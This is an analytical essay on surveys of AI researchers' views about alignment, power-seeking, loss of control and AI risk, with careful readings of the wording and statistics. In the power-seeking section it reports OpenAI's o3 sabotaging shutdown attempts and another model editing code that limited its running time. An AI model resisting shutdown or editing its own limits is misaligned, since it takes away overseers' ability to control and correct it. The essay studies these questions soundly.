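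The meaning of "as valuable" also depends on which "other problems" respondents had in mind. Most of them presumably work on something else, which they chose because they think it worthwhile, so "as valuable" is a fairly strong endorsement from them. In 2023, 70% said that the problem was at least as valuable to work on as others, compared with about 36% in 2016. Asking for a comparison doesn't seem to push everyone towards the middle answer, though, since respondents were quite willing to say that this problem was harder than others in AI.

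Someone might also think the problem is important but distant. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows signs of this view. It asked how people worried about AI risk misunderstand AI research. Of the 74 respondents who described a misunderstanding, 13 wrote that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Another nine mentioned how far research is from systems that can handle general, open-ended tasks. Researchers who hold these views could easily think the problem can wait.

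However, the expected date of HLMI explains the trend poorly. The aggregate date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, while the balance of opinion on value rose by 42 points. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, but the balance rose by only 14 points. Researchers may have become more willing to work on distant problems, or they may have begun to see the problem in existing systems.

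A third possibility is that respondents think the problem matters but do not know how to make progress on it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, thought it "crazy" not to rank the problem among the most important in the field. A reply quoted the principle that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it, however serious its consequences. Respondents who apply that principle when rating the value of research would give a lower rating to a problem that seems intractable. Many successful scientists also choose what to work on this way, since they need results within a few years.

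This explanation fits the finding that 57% of respondents think the problem is harder than others, but again it does not fit the trend. The difficulty and value ratings both rose sharply between 2016 and 2022, whereas the value ratings should have fallen if difficulty put people off. Still, the problem may have come to seem both harder and more approachable as more people began working on it and found out what was difficult.

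Finally, some respondents may expect ordinary work to solve the problem. Companies can't easily sell an assistant that ignores what its users want, so they have reasons to work on this whether or not they worry about superhuman machines. Russell similarly wrote in the original comment that even relatively unintelligent systems will need a solution if they operate among people. A researcher could conclude that the problem needs no special effort today, but only by expecting ordinary work to solve a problem that most respondents considered unusually hard. Only 13% thought it easier than other problems.

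The published totals cannot show which of these reasons matters most. But AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, and the same people answered all three questions, so someone could test the explanations. If intractability matters, respondents who call the problem "much harder" should see less value in working on it than others who consider it equally important. If the distance to HLMI matters, respondents who expect HLMI later should also see less value in working on the problem now.

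### What agreement with the argument means

The question about Russell's argument combines several claims, so two researchers can both answer "very important" for opposite reasons. One, thinking of apps that maximise clicks at the expense of their users, might consider mismatched objectives a very important problem today but find the idea of machines gathering resources ridiculous. The other might think engineers can easily correct most mismatches but worry a great deal about systems that resist being switched off.

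The claims also differ greatly in strength. It is hard to deny that a utility function "may not be perfectly aligned" with human values, because people disagree about values and nobody has written them all down. The claim that *any* sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources is much stronger. Answers to ESPAI's separate question about power-seeking were more sceptical than one would expect if the 54% had all accepted this part of the passage.

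Respondents can agree that the argument points at an important problem even if they think the argument itself is flawed. The phrase "this problem" in the other two questions is also ambiguous. A respondent who calls it "much harder" than other problems might be thinking of the old philosophical difficulty of saying what people value, or of the engineering difficulty of getting a neural network to pursue any chosen goal. The two difficulties call for quite different research.

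It is just as unclear what the 14% who answered "no" in 2023 were rejecting. Some may think that advanced AI will be safe. Others may object to describing advanced AI as a system that maximises a utility function, which was a natural description in 2014. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of text and on human feedback, without writing down a utility function. The problem may still apply to these models, since Marklund and colleagues' theorem also covers objectives that a system learns from data. But a respondent who objected to the description could reject Russell's wording and still worry about misaligned AI.

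### Priority for safety research in general

ESPAI also includes a more general question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The share of respondents who think society should prioritise it more is far larger than the share who think Russell's problem is more valuable to work on than other problems.

| Priority for AI safety research, compared with now | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
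|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |

On these figures, 49% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. (The 2016 figures are those AI Impacts gave alongside the 2022 results. The original paper's figures are slightly different and put the share at 47% or 48%.) As with Russell's questions, nearly all of the change came before the 2022 survey. The share who chose "more" hardly changed, while the share who chose "much more" more than doubled.

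The questionnaire defines AI safety research broadly, as any AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise potential risks rather than to improve what AI systems can do. Its examples include research on long-term existential risks, making machine learning easier for people to interpret, proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. The last has little to do with risk. A respondent who rejects Russell's argument could still want much more safety research, for example because they want hospitals to understand the software they use.

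In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a version of the definition with one more example, research on finding and reducing bias in AI models. The addition made no significant difference to the answers. The older version was already broad, so this result doesn't show that the definition's breadth is unimportant. Testing whether breadth matters would require a comparison with a version that covered only research on keeping very advanced systems under control.

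The gap between 70% and 31% comes from different baselines as well as the breadth of the definition. The general question compares safety research with its current level of priority, while the question about Russell's problem compares it with other problems in AI. Suppose a researcher thinks that 1% of AI research is about safety and that 2% should be. That researcher would answer "more" or "much more" to the general question, but could still think that most other problems deserve more attention than Russell's.

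The priority society already gives safety research can also change between surveys. If it was higher in 2023 than in 2016, respondents who said "more" in 2023 were asking for a higher level than those who said it in 2016, and the rise from 49% to 70% would understate how much opinion had changed.

Only 8% of respondents in 2023 wanted less safety research, and this group does not necessarily think AI is safe. One commenter on Mowshowitz's article said that more safety work would be bad if it did not improve safety and instead helped people lobby for harmful policies or for rules that protect established companies.

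### Two readings of the 2016 answers

The 2016 answers led people to opposite conclusions about what machine learning researchers thought of AI safety. In AI Impacts' summary, Katja Grace wrote that the researchers showed "broad support" for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". Two thirds of respondents considered Russell's problem at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and 11% wanted less. Grace had wondered whether the researchers who spoke publicly about AI risk were a loud minority, and she took the survey as confirmation that support was widespread.

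Some people who work on AI safety read the same results very differently, pointing out that more than 60% of respondents had called work on Russell's problem less valuable than work on other problems. They said that agreeing that an argument points at an important problem is much weaker than agreeing that researchers should be working now to prevent an existential catastrophe. They also thought that surveys could miss how people really felt. In their experience, many machine learning researchers disliked the terms "safety" and "value alignment" themselves, and often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction.

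The sceptics have the stronger argument about 2016. Grace's "third" is correct, but nearly two thirds said the opposite, so it is strange to call this broad support for the conclusion that people should work on the problem. The word "premises" is also too strong, because the question did not separate them. At least 33% of respondents must have considered the problem at least moderately important but less valuable to work on than other problems. Whether those people count as supporters or opponents depends on whether one looks only at the answers about importance or only at the answers about value.

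Grace had stronger evidence about safety research in general, since people who wanted more of it outnumbered those who wanted less by about four to one. The sceptics' best evidence was the share of respondents who thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems, but that share fell from 63% in 2016 to 40% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. The sceptics' point about informal attitudes is harder to check, because a researcher can tick "very important" in an anonymous survey and still be dismissive when a colleague brings up the subject.

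## Will AI systems seek power, and could people lose control of them?

The fourth claim in the risk argument is that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, and the fifth is that people may lose control of them. In 2023 AI Impacts added a question that comes closer than Russell's argument to testing the power-seeking claim on its own, and another about whether AI systems will be able to explain their choices. One version of the survey's extinction question mentions loss of control.

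### Eleven traits in 2043

AI Impacts asked respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait. The traits concern alignment, trustworthiness, predictability, self-direction, capabilities and how easily users can get round a system's safeguards. The table shows six of them.

| Trait of at least some leading systems in 2043 | Answers |
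|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82% said likely or very likely |
| Can talk like a human expert on most topics | 81% said likely or very likely |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise humans | 69% said likely or very likely |
| Sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal, without humans intending this | Median of "even chance" or higher |
| Can be trusted to explain their actions accurately | Median of "even chance" (40–60%) |
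| Take actions to attain power | Median below "even chance" |

Power-seeking was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below "even chance". Grace and colleagues find this notable because they consider it arguably the most sinister. But respondents disagreed about it. No more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait, so at least 45% rated power-seeking as more likely than "very unlikely".

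Most respondents expected AI systems to find ways to reach their goals that nobody had planned, but at least half thought it unlikely that any leading system would take actions to attain power. These answers are consistent, even though power helps with almost any goal and a system good at finding such methods might be expected to seek it sooner or later. Developers might, for example, train systems specifically not to grab resources, or give them few opportunities to do so.

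### How little "at least some systems" requires

The statement about power-seeking is true if even one system seeks power. Suppose there are 20 leading systems in 2043 and each has a 5% chance of ever taking actions to attain power. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system does so is 64%, so someone who thinks each system is very unlikely to seek power should still answer "likely". The chances would not be independent, because companies train their systems in similar ways and may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, either all the systems seek power or none do, and the probability stays at 5%.

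The wording is also weak because the power trait, unlike the deception trait, isn't limited to behavior that humans did not intend. If a company told an AI system to buy a controlling stake in a rival, and the system did it, that would arguably count. Respondents may have pictured something much more dramatic, such as a machine trying to take over a country. Few said they were confused by the question, with Grace and colleagues excluding between 2 and 18 "I don't understand" answers per trait.

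The claim that at least one leading system will seek power is so weak that doubt about it is quite informative. A researcher who gives it a 25% chance cannot consistently give a higher chance to any particular leading system seeking power, or to power-seeking being normal among such systems.

Agreement would have told us much less. The argument in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Grace and colleagues cite when they explain why the trait matters, requires that some systems seek power in unintended ways that do great damage (more than a trillion dollars' worth, say) because of problems with their objectives. Some of this power-seeking must then grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that outcome must be an existential catastrophe. A respondent could be certain that some system in 2043 will try to acquire extra computing power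 and still reject all of these premises.

The 2043 date may also have affected the answers, because the same survey's aggregate forecast did not reach a 50% chance of HLMI until 2047. Some respondents may have doubted that systems in 2043 would be capable enough to seek power, without doubting that more capable systems would eventually do so. A system need not match people at everything to seek power, but how much ability it needs is a matter of opinion.

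The statement may already be true if read loosely. 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) collects examples from recent models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Another model tried to edit the code that limited how long it could work. Whether more running time counts as power is debatable, but it is the sort of resource the theory predicts systems will want. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has worried about AI disempowering humanity since 2016, so it is not a neutral judge of which examples matter. If the examples do count, the trait appeared about 18 years early. The 2023 round is the only published one with this question, so it is unknown whether such cases have changed researchers' minds.

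### The same claim inside Russell's argument

Russell's claim about power is much stronger, since it covers *any* sufficiently capable system. In 2023, 86% of respondents said that Russell's passage described a problem that was at least moderately important. Someone who accepts Russell's claim and expects sufficiently capable systems by 2043 should think it likely that at least one system will take actions to attain power, but the typical respondent considered this less likely than not.

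Timing could reconcile the two results. A researcher who fully agrees with the passage, but sees only a 30% chance of sufficiently capable systems by 2043, should put the chance of power-seeking by then at around 30%, which is in the "unlikely" range. Alternatively, many of the people who called Russell's problem important may have been thinking mainly of mismatched objectives.

Both explanations are probably true of some people, and the released data could help to tell them apart. If the software assigned the two questions independently, roughly 310 people answered both. An analyst could then look at those who called Russell's problem very important but power-seeking unlikely, and check when they expect HLMI if they also answered that question. If timing is the main reason, they should expect it late. Until someone does this, the 86% is poor evidence that researchers accept the power-seeking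 claim.

### Will users know a system's true reasons in 2028?

Power-seeking would be less dangerous if people could see why a system acted as it did, because they could step in early. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a particular choice. Knowing the true reasons meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision was a good one.

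Most respondents doubted it:

| Chance that users will be able to know | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (over 90%) | 5% |

(These add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts gives the first figure as 5% on its web page about the survey, which must be a misprint, since the page's figures add up to only 80%.)

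The median answer for 2043 was higher, an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The difference does not measure fifteen years of expected progress, because the 2028 question is about typical systems, while one trustworthy system would be enough in 2043. A researcher who expected no progress between the two dates could still give the second question a higher probability.

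### Extinction through loss of control, and by any route

Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about the worst outcomes. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the control version, they estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. The third version, new in 2023, added a 100-year limit to the general one.

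| Version | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| General, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Opinions also varied widely around the median. In 2023, the middle half of answers to the control version spanned 29 percentage points.

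The control version measures the combined probability that people lose control and that the result is this bad. One researcher who answers 10% might think that loss of control has a 10% chance of happening and would certainly be this bad. Another might think that it has a 50% chance of happening, but that people would have an 80% chance of recovering. These two researchers would give the same answer despite disagreeing a great deal about the fifth claim in the argument.

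It is also unclear which outcome respondents had in mind. AI Impacts chose the wording to include disasters that would effectively end humanity's role in the world without killing everyone, and acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. In written comments, some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster. Headlines about the "risk of extinction" can therefore overstate what respondents meant.

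### Why the narrower disaster seemed more likely

The answers to the control question are higher than the answers to the general question, but they should be equal or lower. Any disaster in which people fail to control advanced AI systems is also a disaster caused by AI advances. The general question covers these cases and others, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus. Someone who gives 10% to disaster through loss of control and 3% to disaster by other routes alone must therefore give 13% to disaster by any route.

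Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and one group might have happened to contain more worried people. That is hard to believe for the 2023 results, where the means differ by 3.2 points. Given how much the answers varied, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but came from far fewer people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The control version had the higher mean in both years, so the wording probably made a difference.

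Rounding explains why the difference looks so big. Mowshowitz points out that people tend to answer 5% or 10% and almost never 7%. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general version answered 10% or more, compared with 51% for the control version. The median was therefore 5% in one case and 10% in the other, although only about four people in a hundred would have had to answer differently to close the gap. Mowshowitz suggests that the "real" median is more like 8%. (Grace and colleagues write in one place that these respondents gave "greater than" 10%, but that cannot be right, because if 51% had gone above 10%, the median would have too.)

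The control median of 10% is therefore fragile. About 340 of the 661 respondents gave 10% or more, so another 20 respondents with lower estimates would have brought the median below 10%. AI Impacts has calculated that the survey's headline median would still be 5% even if the least worried people had all dropped out or skipped the question, but the control median is not this robust.

But rounding cannot explain the difference in means, or why the control version was higher in both years. Mowshowitz wonders whether respondents committed the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with a description of a woman named Linda, who many people thought was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Similarly, a respondent asked about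 "future AI advances" may not think of any particular way for things to go wrong, while the phrase "human inability to control" supplies one.

The vividness explanation fits the evidence, but so does a simpler one, that some respondents misread the question. The control version can sound as if it assumes people will be unable to control AI and asks only how likely that is to end in disaster. Anyone who read it that way would tend to give a higher number. The wording might also draw attention to disempowerment, which seems a more natural result of losing control than extinction does. AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking about a different cause, such as an AI-designed virus. If answers to that version were also higher than answers to the general question, vividness would be the better explanation. If only the control version had higher answers, misreading would look more likely.

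Wording can have much larger effects than this one. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the format. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that researchers' answers would fall in the same way. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI would have met more such examples, yet their median answer on the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought about it little. This is only partly reassuring, since some people may think about the subject a lot because they are worried.

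(The article's evidence on this point includes a table that is best ignored. It has 71% of those who had thought a lot giving more than a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. Another table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5%, and both cannot be true.)

Grace argues that the different versions of the question can be combined to give a minimum. If the median respondent gives at least a 5% chance to disaster within 100 years, or to disaster through loss of control, then the median for disaster of any kind at any time should also be at least 5%. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the median for disaster through loss of control was 10%, which would make the general median at least 10%. The median among people who answered the general question was 5%. Either the loss-of-control wording raised people's answers or the general wording left out some of their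 worries, and the published answers do not show which.

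## How much concern do eleven named risk scenarios deserve?

Someone can think there is a 10% chance that people lose control of AI with disastrous results and still be more worried about deepfakes. In 2023 AI Impacts added a survey question that covered both misaligned AI and more familiar problems. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers whether each of eleven scenarios deserves "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" or "extreme concern" over the next thirty years.

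### The ratings

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| AI systems worsen economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals | 71% |
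| Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | over 30% |
| **A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe** | over 30% |
| People interact less with other humans because they spend more time with AI systems | over 30% |
| Near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| **AI systems with the wrong goals gain great power and shrink the human role in decisions** | over 30% |
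| Near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives | over 30% |

The two scenarios in bold are about AI systems with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues give exact shares for six of the eleven scenarios and show the other five, including these two, only as bars in a chart. In the preprint, they write that six scenarios passed 50%. Five of those are at the top of the table, and economic powerlessness fell short, so only one of the five scenarios without an exact figure passed. It was probably bias, which comes sixth in the chart. At least one of the wrong-goals scenarios therefore got between 30% and 50%, and probably both did. The anonymised data from AI Impacts would give the exact figures and show how many people chose "extreme".

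The combined share counts "substantial" and "extreme" answers together, so it could hide a minority who are extremely concerned about misaligned AI. The order of the chart is some evidence against this. Grace and colleagues arranged the scenarios from most to least extreme concern, and they seem to have given extra weight to "extreme" answers, since inequality (71%) ranks above dangerous groups (73%). Even so, the catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals ranks only seventh, and the reduced human role ranks tenth.

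Only 115 respondents added a scenario of their own, and 75% of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern. The other 25% wrote in a scenario that did not worry them much, perhaps because some used the box for general comments. Mowshowitz thought "other" should have been the biggest worry, because so much is missing from the list. Privacy, for example, is not on it.

AI Impacts has published results from the 2024 round of ESPAI on its website, so the 2023 answers are no longer the newest. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarizes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but it does not include ratings of these scenarios.

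### A catastrophe, or a smaller role for humans

The two wrong-goals scenarios are quite different. In the catastrophe scenario, one powerful system does something terrible, such as developing and using powerful weapons. This could happen quickly, and the system wouldn't have to be better than people at everything. A military system that misidentified its targets on a huge scale might count. The system also wouldn't have to seek power, since its developers could have given it all the power it needed.

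In the other scenario, several systems become very powerful and humans make fewer of the decisions. This sounds gradual, and it is closer to the argument about power-seeking and loss of control. But the wording covers both systems taking power against people's wishes and companies handing over one decision after another because the systems are cheaper than managers. It also covers any reduction in the human role, from no longer setting airline ticket prices to losing all influence over the future of humanity.

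The catastrophe ranks higher on the list than the reduced human role, even though a reduced human role seems easier to bring about. Respondents probably considered how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it was. Or some of them may not mind machines making more decisions, even machines whose goals are slightly off.

Worry about badly chosen objectives can also appear in the ratings of other scenarios. A system that recommends videos to keep people watching might shift public opinion towards extreme views without anybody intending it, which would be a good example of Russell's argument. A respondent worried about this would probably express it under "AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends", which 79% rated a substantial or extreme concern. Others who gave it that rating were presumably thinking of governments and advertisers who use AI to manipulate people on purpose.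 The rating does not separate these two groups, so ratings of the wrong-goals scenarios may understate how many researchers worry about objectives.

### What "concern" measures

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might concern respondents because it is especially likely, because it would be especially disastrous, or both, and that they can't tell from their results which reason applies. The ratings are therefore hard to use as evidence about the premises of the risk argument, which are mostly claims about what is likely to happen.

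Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system with badly set goals will cause a disaster in the next thirty years, and expects it to kill about 100,000 people. Another puts the chance at 1%, but expects such a disaster to kill five million. Both expect 50,000 deaths on average, and both might reasonably answer "substantial concern", even though the first thinks the disaster is 50 times as likely as the second does.

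If people multiplied likelihood by severity, extinction would outweigh every other risk. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million deaths on average, 1,600 times as many as in the example. In the same survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from HLMI, such as human extinction. If they had all multiplied this way and taken a wrong-goals catastrophe to mean extinction, at least 58% should have called that scenario an extreme concern. The true share was almost certainly lower, since probably no more than half called it a substantial or extreme concern.

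One explanation is that respondents based their concern mainly on likelihood. Another is that they pictured a catastrophe much smaller than extinction, which the wording allows. They may also have expected the extremely bad outcome to come about another way, such as through a dictator or an engineered virus, both of which got 73%.

Mowshowitz considers it contradictory to give AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction without having "extreme" concern about it. That may be right about any individual who did so, but the published totals don't show whether many did. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, and more than 30% rated the wrong-goals catastrophe a substantial or extreme concern. These could be largely the same people. All respondents had to answer the question about outcomes from HLMI, so anyone with the released data could count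 how many gave 10% or more but said that a wrong-goals catastrophe deserved little or no concern.

The word "deserve" also makes the answers harder to interpret. A researcher who considers misaligned AI a serious danger might still choose "a little concern" because they think it already gets plenty of attention, or that worrying about it now would achieve nothing. Mowshowitz suggests that people may also say they are concerned about deepfakes and biased hiring software because these are socially respectable things to worry about.

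### Thirty years

The thirty-year limit probably lowered the ranking of some scenarios, because it ended in 2053, only six years after the aggregate forecast for HLMI. Someone who accepted every step of the risk argument but expected HLMI in 2080 could fairly say that a wrong-goals catastrophe deserved no concern before 2053. Someone else with the same beliefs might choose "extreme", reasoning that people should spend those thirty years preparing. The question leaves unclear whether the limit applies to the harm or only to the concern.

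Timing should matter even more for the two scenarios about near-full automation of labor, which rank ninth and last. The aggregate forecast put the chance that all occupations would be automated at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so near-full automation might well not happen before 2053, however much people would suffer if it did.

Most of the scenarios at the top of the list needed little or no further progress in AI. People were already using AI to make deepfakes in 2023, and governments were already using it for surveillance. This fits another of Mowshowitz's suggestions, that respondents imagined machines that could do everything when they forecast HLMI, but thought of the AI they knew when they read the word "concerning". The clear exception is the scenario in which people spend more time with AI systems and less with each other, which could easily happen without any new technology but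 came only eighth.

### A low rank is compatible with a lot of concern

Respondents judged each scenario separately and could rate all eleven as extreme concerns. A low rank therefore means only that fewer people were very concerned about a scenario than about those ranked above it, not that researchers think misaligned AI deserves little concern. If more than 30% of 1,345 people rated each wrong-goals scenario a substantial or extreme concern, that is over 400 researchers per scenario.

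For the same reason, the ranking doesn't show that anyone considers false information such as deepfakes worse than a catastrophe. Suppose 86 out of 100 researchers call false information a substantial concern, and 45 of those 86 call a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals an extreme concern. False information would rank higher, by 86% to 45%, even though those 45 researchers are more worried about the catastrophe. Only the other 41 are more worried about false information, and they are not very worried about the catastrophe.

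Scientific American reports that some critics think attention to existential risk distracts society from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and violations of privacy and labor rights. The ratings show that researchers can worry about both. Since 86% were very concerned about false information and more than 30% about a wrong-goals catastrophe, at least 16% were very concerned about both, and the real overlap is probably much larger. A more direct test of the critics' claim would be to check in the released data whether the researchers most worried about wrong goals rated bias lower than the others did. Even that would only show what researchers worry about, and the critics are more interested in what gets attention from governments and the press.

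It is harder to say whether 30% or 40% is a lot. Both figures are lower than the 54% who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but those answers have no thirty-year limit and do not require a catastrophe. The gap is roughly what one would expect if some researchers thought the problem was real but either distant or unlikely to end in disaster.

### The same worry in other words

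Surveys of the public show how much these numbers depend on wording. Grace and colleagues compare their results with three American polls from 2023. On false information the results agree closely. 85% of people in a YouGov poll were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, and about 80% in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll considered misinformation an important concern, compared with 86% of the researchers. They agree much less about jobs:

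| Survey | What the question was about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI reducing the total number of jobs | 75% expected it |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Mass unemployment | 68% concerned |
| YouGov | Replacement of jobs | 50% concerned |
| ESPAI | Near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless | 47% substantially or extremely concerned |

Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers differ partly because people think more severe scenarios are less likely. This would explain why Gallup's figure is the highest and ESPAI's the lowest, but not why "mass unemployment" worried more people than "replacement of jobs", which sounds milder. The polls also used different answer options and questioned different people, so severity can't explain all the differences. But if wording can matter this much in a question about jobs, it probably can in a question about wrong goals too.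 The share might have been quite different if ESPAI had left out the word "catastrophe".

The Harris poll also gives some reason to doubt that people worry about AI only because they are unfamiliar with it. The one-third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest, which fits that idea, but the researchers were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

The best recent comparison among experts is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3,718 researchers described their concerns in their own words, most often mentioning malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, reports that 3% were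 most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence.

Most of the difference from ESPAI, where more than 30% were very concerned about each of the wrong-goals scenarios, probably comes from the question format. Misinformation falls roughly tenfold, from 86% to 8.8%, and out-of-control AI falls by a similar factor of at least ten and perhaps fifteen. It is easy to tick "substantial" eleven times, whereas people who write their own answer tend to mention the one or two things that come to mind first. The categories also don't match exactly, because a threat to human existence is much narrower than a smaller role for humans in decisions.

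The boundaries between the written topics are also unclear. The team defined malicious use as intentional harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use. But its example of misuse is a comment that AI is a powerful tool that people can misuse "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice than error. Sorting the answers differently could easily have changed the order of the top topics.

The article's title is a question, and its subtitle gives the answer as "Our survey suggests not". Some of the written answers support this. One researcher, whose answer the team counted under malicious use, wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". But most people who named a different concern did not necessarily reject existential danger. A researcher who found extinction and misinformation equally alarming, but wrote about misinformation, would not be counted in the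 3%. The written answers are good evidence that few researchers put existential danger first, but much weaker evidence of how many are concerned about it at all.

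## Agree-or-disagree statements in two other large surveys

ESPAI respondents usually answer with a probability or choose a point on a scale. In two other large surveys, researchers marked whether they agreed with statements. One covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The other is the University College London survey, whose respondents also wrote about their biggest worry.

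### Researchers who also guessed the result

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). To qualify, people had to have co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. By their count, 6,323 people qualified, and 327 of them (about 5%) took part in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT launched.

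These 327 respondents were not a random sample. Michael and colleagues advertised on Twitter and mailing lists, handed out stickers at a conference, and promised to give $10 to charity for each response. Of those who took part, 37% heard about the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while people in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members.

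The survey had 32 statements, and the possible answers were "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a neutral answer because they wanted people to work out which side they were on. Someone who thought "it depends" but leaned slightly against a statement was supposed to choose "weakly disagree". People could also call the question ill-posed, say they didn't know enough, or decline to answer. The published percentages exclude these people, who were never more than a fifth of respondents.

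Respondents then guessed what share of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. They wanted to see where researchers misjudge their colleagues, and took the idea from a survey of philosophers.

Four statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) and large-scale effects of AI:

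| Statement, slightly shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent developments in large-scale machine learning are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation of labor by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
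| It is plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

The first two statements are only loosely connected with the risk argument. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told people to use whatever definition they thought best. A respondent who expects AGI to be wonderful can agree that it should be a priority, since the statement mentions benefits as well as risks. A respondent can also agree that there have been significant steps toward AGI without expecting the same methods to achieve it. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree, which was the largest error in the survey.

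Everyone could answer every statement, so the results show which opinions the same people held, which is hard to see in ESPAI's published totals. Of those who considered AGI a priority, 74% thought recent work was a significant step toward it, compared with 37% of the others. The totals for the last two statements also imply that at least roughly 37% of respondents accepted a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but rejected a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, so they doubted some step between very powerful AI and disaster.

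The accurate guesses about AGI are weak evidence for Michael and colleagues' conclusion that researchers know it is a controversial subject, though the conclusion may be true. People with no idea what their colleagues thought would guess about 50% on average, only seven or eight points from the right answers. The guess of 37% for the catastrophe statement is harder to explain this way. Uninformed guessing could also explain part of the 16-point gap on social change, although respondents may simply have underestimated how many of their colleagues expected so much change.

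### What 36% accepted and 64% rejected

The catastrophe statement looks like a direct test of the risk argument, but who can agree with it depends heavily on a few words.

The most troublesome word is "plausible". A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the survey team, said the word might mean a chance of 1% or more to one person and "not completely impossible" to another. The team member called this fair and explained that people who tried out early versions had pushed for wordings that seemed open to debate. Other readers may take "plausible" to mean fairly likely, so two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could give opposite answers.

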